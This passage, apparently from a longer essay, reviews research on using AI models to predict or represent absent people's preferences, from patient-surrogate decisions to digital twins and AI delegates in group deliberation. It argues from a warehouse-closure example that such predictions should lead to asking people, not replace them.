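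The finding about talking is less certain than the rest. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs, which found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate. But in research on couples described in *I Wish I Knew*, planning for future care did not predict how well people knew their partners' preferences.

Some of the errors come from the surrogates' own views. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates want to respect their partners' wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. Patients also change their minds. About 30% do so unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, so even a perfect record of what someone wanted last year would sometimes be out of date.

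A rule that ignores the individual patient is a fairer benchmark for the surrogates' 68% success rate than a coin toss. Shalowitz and the same colleagues tested one in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios in this comparison were easier. On average, then, surrogates who knew the patient did no better than a one-sentence rule about what most Americans want. A transport manager who speaks for the drivers might likewise do no better than the rule "drivers don't want longer commutes."

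### A model of one patient

Some ethicists objected that even an accurate rule of this kind would fail to respect patients, because it relies on other people's preferences and ignores the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed answering this objection by training a language model further on one patient's emails, medical records and past treatment decisions. The family and doctors could then ask the model what the patient would choose.

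*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had finished and tested such a model by April 2026. The closest study was *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used other machine-learning methods and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its predictions were correct up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as human surrogates usually are.

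Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the model is unnecessary if the patient's emails show what the patient wanted, because the family can read them and also see when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether the patient was joking. If the emails don't show it, the model is unhelpful, because it will still produce a plausible answer in the patient's style, but base it on general patterns in its training. Marchegiani would instead have an AI search the records and quote the patient's own statements, with dates and sources.

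The warehouse agent could easily do this by telling the chief, "In March the foreman wrote that the yard was 'already tight at four an hour.'" That is more useful than a paragraph in the foreman's style, because the chief can judge what the foreman meant. But Marchegiani leaves out a third case, in which no single message gives the answer but several together make it likely.

### Simulated individuals

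*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer a long survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

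The first version of the study became famous for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this didn't mean that 85% of the predictions were right. It meant that the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, who didn't always give the same answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the accuracy directly:

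| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the measure behind the famous figure, the best simulation now scores about 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75%, so a model can score high with little information about each person. Interviewing people improves the predictions, but using their age, race and politics improves them very little. An agent told only that the foreman is a 55-year-old man who works on a dock has almost no basis for predicting his opinions.

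These results also show how Marchegiani's third case works. Interviewees stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and their interviews gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A careful reader could make the same inference, but not across thousands of messages. The model also answered the remaining questions, for which it had little evidence. An agent should therefore quote the passages that support each prediction, or say that it found none.

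The method requires a two-hour interview with each person it simulates, so it still involves asking people questions. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. That may be worthwhile if a company will use the simulation for years. For a single closure, the agent would learn more by asking people about the yard for ten minutes.

### What simulations get wrong

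Average accuracy also doesn't show which people a model gets wrong. Suppose 10 of the 40 people on the night shift can't work overtime because they care for someone at home, and the other 30 would accept it. A model that predicts "would accept overtime" for all 40 is right 75% of the time but wrong about all 10 people who would object.

Simulations tend to make this kind of mistake. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared how people and models of them, called digital twins, answered the same questions on a wide range of subjects. According to Park and colleagues' summary, the twins leaned toward stereotypes, varied too little and behaved more rationally than people do. Park and colleagues found the same problems when their model had only basic details such as age and politics. Its simulation of a given person matched that person's answers 61% of the time, but matched a simulation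 of nobody in particular 75% of the time. When the model had interviews and survey answers, its simulation matched the person 73% of the time and the simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time.

Even the better simulations were too uniform, with answers that varied 87% as much as real ones. In five experiments, they also exaggerated how strongly people react to changes, typically by a factor of about five. If the agent tested two wordings of an announcement on a simulated workforce, it would probably overestimate how much the wording matters.

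Other tests give less reason for confidence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's personality scores from text they had written. Many models kept their average error low by predicting typical scores. The old GPT-4 had the clearest success, but it was limited. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 examples of one person's moral choices, which did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's next choices. Simple statistical models learned much more from the same examples, so the examples did contain useful information. Claude Opus 4.5 did learn from people's earlier choices between lotteries, as Ellis and Huang found, so the failure may depend on the model or the subject. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also found that asking one model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variety of human answers, so running the same prompt 40 times won't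 give the agent the range of views found on a night shift.

Predicting what people do may be harder than predicting what they say. Park's participants also played games with real money, in which they chose how much to share or whether to trust someone. The interviews didn't improve predictions of these choices, and the model did no better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. A simulated driver's statement that he would stay after the closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the real driver will.

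None of these tests covers facts like how many trucks can turn in South's yard, which a model could get wrong even if it correctly predicted all of the foreman's political opinions.

### An empty chair at the meeting

Raising a missing viewpoint is easier than predicting an absent person's answer, because the viewpoint only has to be worth discussing. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool for this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university could become more sustainable. The students had all volunteered and already cared about the subject. They split into four groups and talked for half an hour while the tool transcribed them. It then generated three fictional people whom their decisions might affect, each with a job, an income, political views and a life story. Each group chose one and read what that person might object to or find missing.

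The students said the tool made them discuss perspectives they had overlooked. Several of the invented people owned small businesses, and the final list of questions for an expert panel included some about what the policies would cost such businesses. Students found the questions written by the tool less useful, because these were often too general or repeated ones already on the list. One student feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices."

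The experiment had no comparison group, so a simple reminder to think about who was missing might have worked as well. Fulay and Roy also did not check the invented objections with real business owners. The tool seems to have succeeded at raising viewpoints, but the experiment did not test whether it predicted anyone's answers. The tool also often invented members of the university's facilities staff, who would have to carry out the policies. The organizers could have invited real facilities staff, since the university already employed them.

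If the chief's agent invents a neighbor who worries about trucks at night, the chief should treat that worry as a question for the council, not as evidence that the neighbors object. The student who worried about substitutes suggested that the tool list missing points without attaching them to a person, which would make this mistake less likely.

### Representatives that take part in a decision

A representative also has to affect the outcome as the absent person would have. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative this way. The representative doesn't have to use the person's words, but when it takes the person's place, the result should be equally good for those involved.

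Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from 2,290 people in the UK, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticism on a person's behalf. When these models replaced one person or the whole group, the revised statement was about as acceptable as before. But another model estimated the acceptability, because the participants never saw the new statements.

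Models without the special training made the revised statements clearly less acceptable, even when they replaced only one person. But when a different model was used to compare the new statements with the originals, the comparison showed little difference between good and poor replacements for one person, apparently because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. A bad representative can therefore pass a test based on outcomes if the procedure would have ignored the person anyway. If the chief never changes a plan for the temporary packers, any model of a packer will lead to the same plan as the real one. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulation and warn against using them to replace human accountability.

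*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measured how satisfied people were with being represented by an AI agent. Each of 746 participants helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget.

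Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and using the ratings above, it would be only about half. Representatives did better on fairness, which people rated about as highly as when they took part in person. The chief's agent most resembles the single AI, which people liked least.

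A representative's influence also depended on how it behaved and which model it used. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, agents pulled the budget further toward the views they represented when they spoke later, or when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents using Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those using the other four models. If the drivers' union paid for a better model than the packers could afford, the drivers might get more of what they wanted for that reason alone.

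An AI agent that speaks for someone must get its authority from that person. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI representatives for people who own shares through investment funds. These people rarely vote, and only 2% of those eligible joined a pilot in which the fund company Vanguard let them choose a voting policy. A model could learn an investor's views and vote on hundreds of proposals for them. Fulay and colleagues say investors must be able to authorize their representatives and hold them accountable, and they worry that investors who have one will stop paying attention. By this standard, the chief can't appoint an agent to speak for the drivers. The drivers would have to choose it, see what it said for them and be able to dismiss it.

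### People who help to build their own agent

The drivers might seem safer if each helped to design the agent that represents them. Fell (2026) tried this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* with 12 people in the UK, using questions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an hour-long interview, the person corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own on a few scenarios, and had the agent revised where the answers differed. Later, the person and the agent answered new questions separately.

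Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new questions, some agents took the same side as the person they represented every time, while others hardly ever did. The agents never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. The agents also resembled each other much more than the people did, and they argued from principles while people talked about their lives. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might not be able to keep warm. That participant's agent supported the proposal and asked for "strong transparency and safeguards."

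The worst results came on a subject the interviews hadn't covered, whether to slow the charging of electric cars when there is little renewable power. Whenever an agent and the person it represented took opposite sides, the agent was in favor. People were thinking about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents' reasoning focused on the electricity grid.

Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine." Participants had corrected their agents until the answers looked right, so they had mostly seen the agents succeed, and they never saw the agents' results on the new questions. Some also changed their own view to match the agent's, which improved the match without improving the agent. Each participant saw only one agent, so none could tell that all the agents sounded alike.

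The study is too small to show how common this is. It also had no group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that helping caused the trust. Some disagreement was also inevitable if people had no settled views on these subjects, which is possible. But the same mechanism would apply at South. A foreman who spends an hour correcting an agent's account of his opinions may also vouch for what it says he thinks about loading bays, a subject nobody discussed.

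### If the predictions were good enough

A defender of prediction can reply that all these errors are temporary. Models are improving, and Park's simulations are already within seven percentage points of people's own consistency. If the agent could predict every answer the night shift would give, asking them would have no value of information, because no answer could change the plan. Prediction would also be quicker and spare people many questions.

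This argument has some force for small matters. If the agent has correctly predicted a driver's preferred shift 50 times, it doesn't need to ask the 51st time. But a closure happens only once, so the agent has no such record to rely on. Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer, but they defend prediction because the alternative is someone else's guess. The foreman can still answer, so here the alternative to the agent's prediction is the foreman's own answer.

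Even a perfect prediction of what the foreman would say might not be what the chief needs. If the foreman would add a week to the estimate to avoid overtime, the prediction would include that week.

If the agent knew exactly what everyone wanted and had a rule for combining their preferences, it could work out which plan suits them best, but that wouldn't mean they had consented. The agent may be certain that the large customer would accept a week without deliveries, but the customer hasn't accepted, and can still refuse or ask for a discount in return. A 2007 paper on patients by Shalowitz and colleagues separates the question of which decision someone gets from the question of who makes it, and better predictions help only with the first.

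The evidence on fairness is more mixed. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, yet most preferred to take part themselves. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of that preference, so better predictions alone might not remove it. People did think being represented by an agent was about as fair as taking part, but that agent had interviewed them first and spoken openly on their behalf. The night shift might feel differently about a prediction made from their emails without their knowledge, and no experiment described here tested that.

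Buy-in is even harder to get from a prediction. Correctly guessing what a driver wants may lead to a good shift, but it can't show the driver that anyone listened. If the driver later learns that the company simulated the conversation instead of having it, the good shift may not make up for that.

People may also change their views when they think or talk about a plan. Participants in the budget experiment changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Both changes are large enough to show that people often revised their first answers. Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest that a model might predict what people would want if they had more time and knowledge. But what the night shift would want could depend on whether they heard first from finance or from the drivers. The agent would have to choose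 which of these conversations to simulate, and could choose the one that favors the chief's plan.

Some people would still rather not take part. Earp and colleagues point out that patients can have preferences about how others decide for them as well as about treatment, and employees may too. The agent could ask each driver once, "May I choose your shifts from what you've told me before, and check with you only if something unusual comes up?" A driver who says yes gives the agent some authority that accurate predictions alone could not give it.

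### Predictions that lead to questions

A prediction does less harm if the agent uses it to decide whom to ask. In the night shift example, 10 of the 40 people can't work overtime. Suppose a second model names 20 people who might object, including 8 of those 10. It is right about only 26 of the 40, or 65%, compared with 75% for the model that predicted no objections. But if the agent talks to those 20 people, it will find 8 of the 10 who need a different schedule. The agent should also talk to a few of the other 20, chosen at random, because otherwise it wouldn't find out what kind of person the model misses.

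Predictions can also help the agent word its questions. If the agent expects the drivers to object to split shifts, it can have two alternatives ready. Earp and colleagues describe a similar suggestion for patients, in which a model drafts instructions about future treatment and the patient corrects them while still able to. Fell's results are a reason for caution, since people may accept a fluent draft that isn't quite what they think. The agent could get the person's own answer before showing its prediction.

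The agent should also write down its predictions before it asks. If it expected the foreman to accept nine trucks an hour and the foreman says six, the chief learns about the yard and also how far to trust the agent's other guesses about South.

While the closure is still secret, the agent may have only predictions to work from. It can label each one as a guess, name the person who could confirm it, and schedule conversations with these people for the first days after the announcement. The notice on the North lease should wait until after these conversations.
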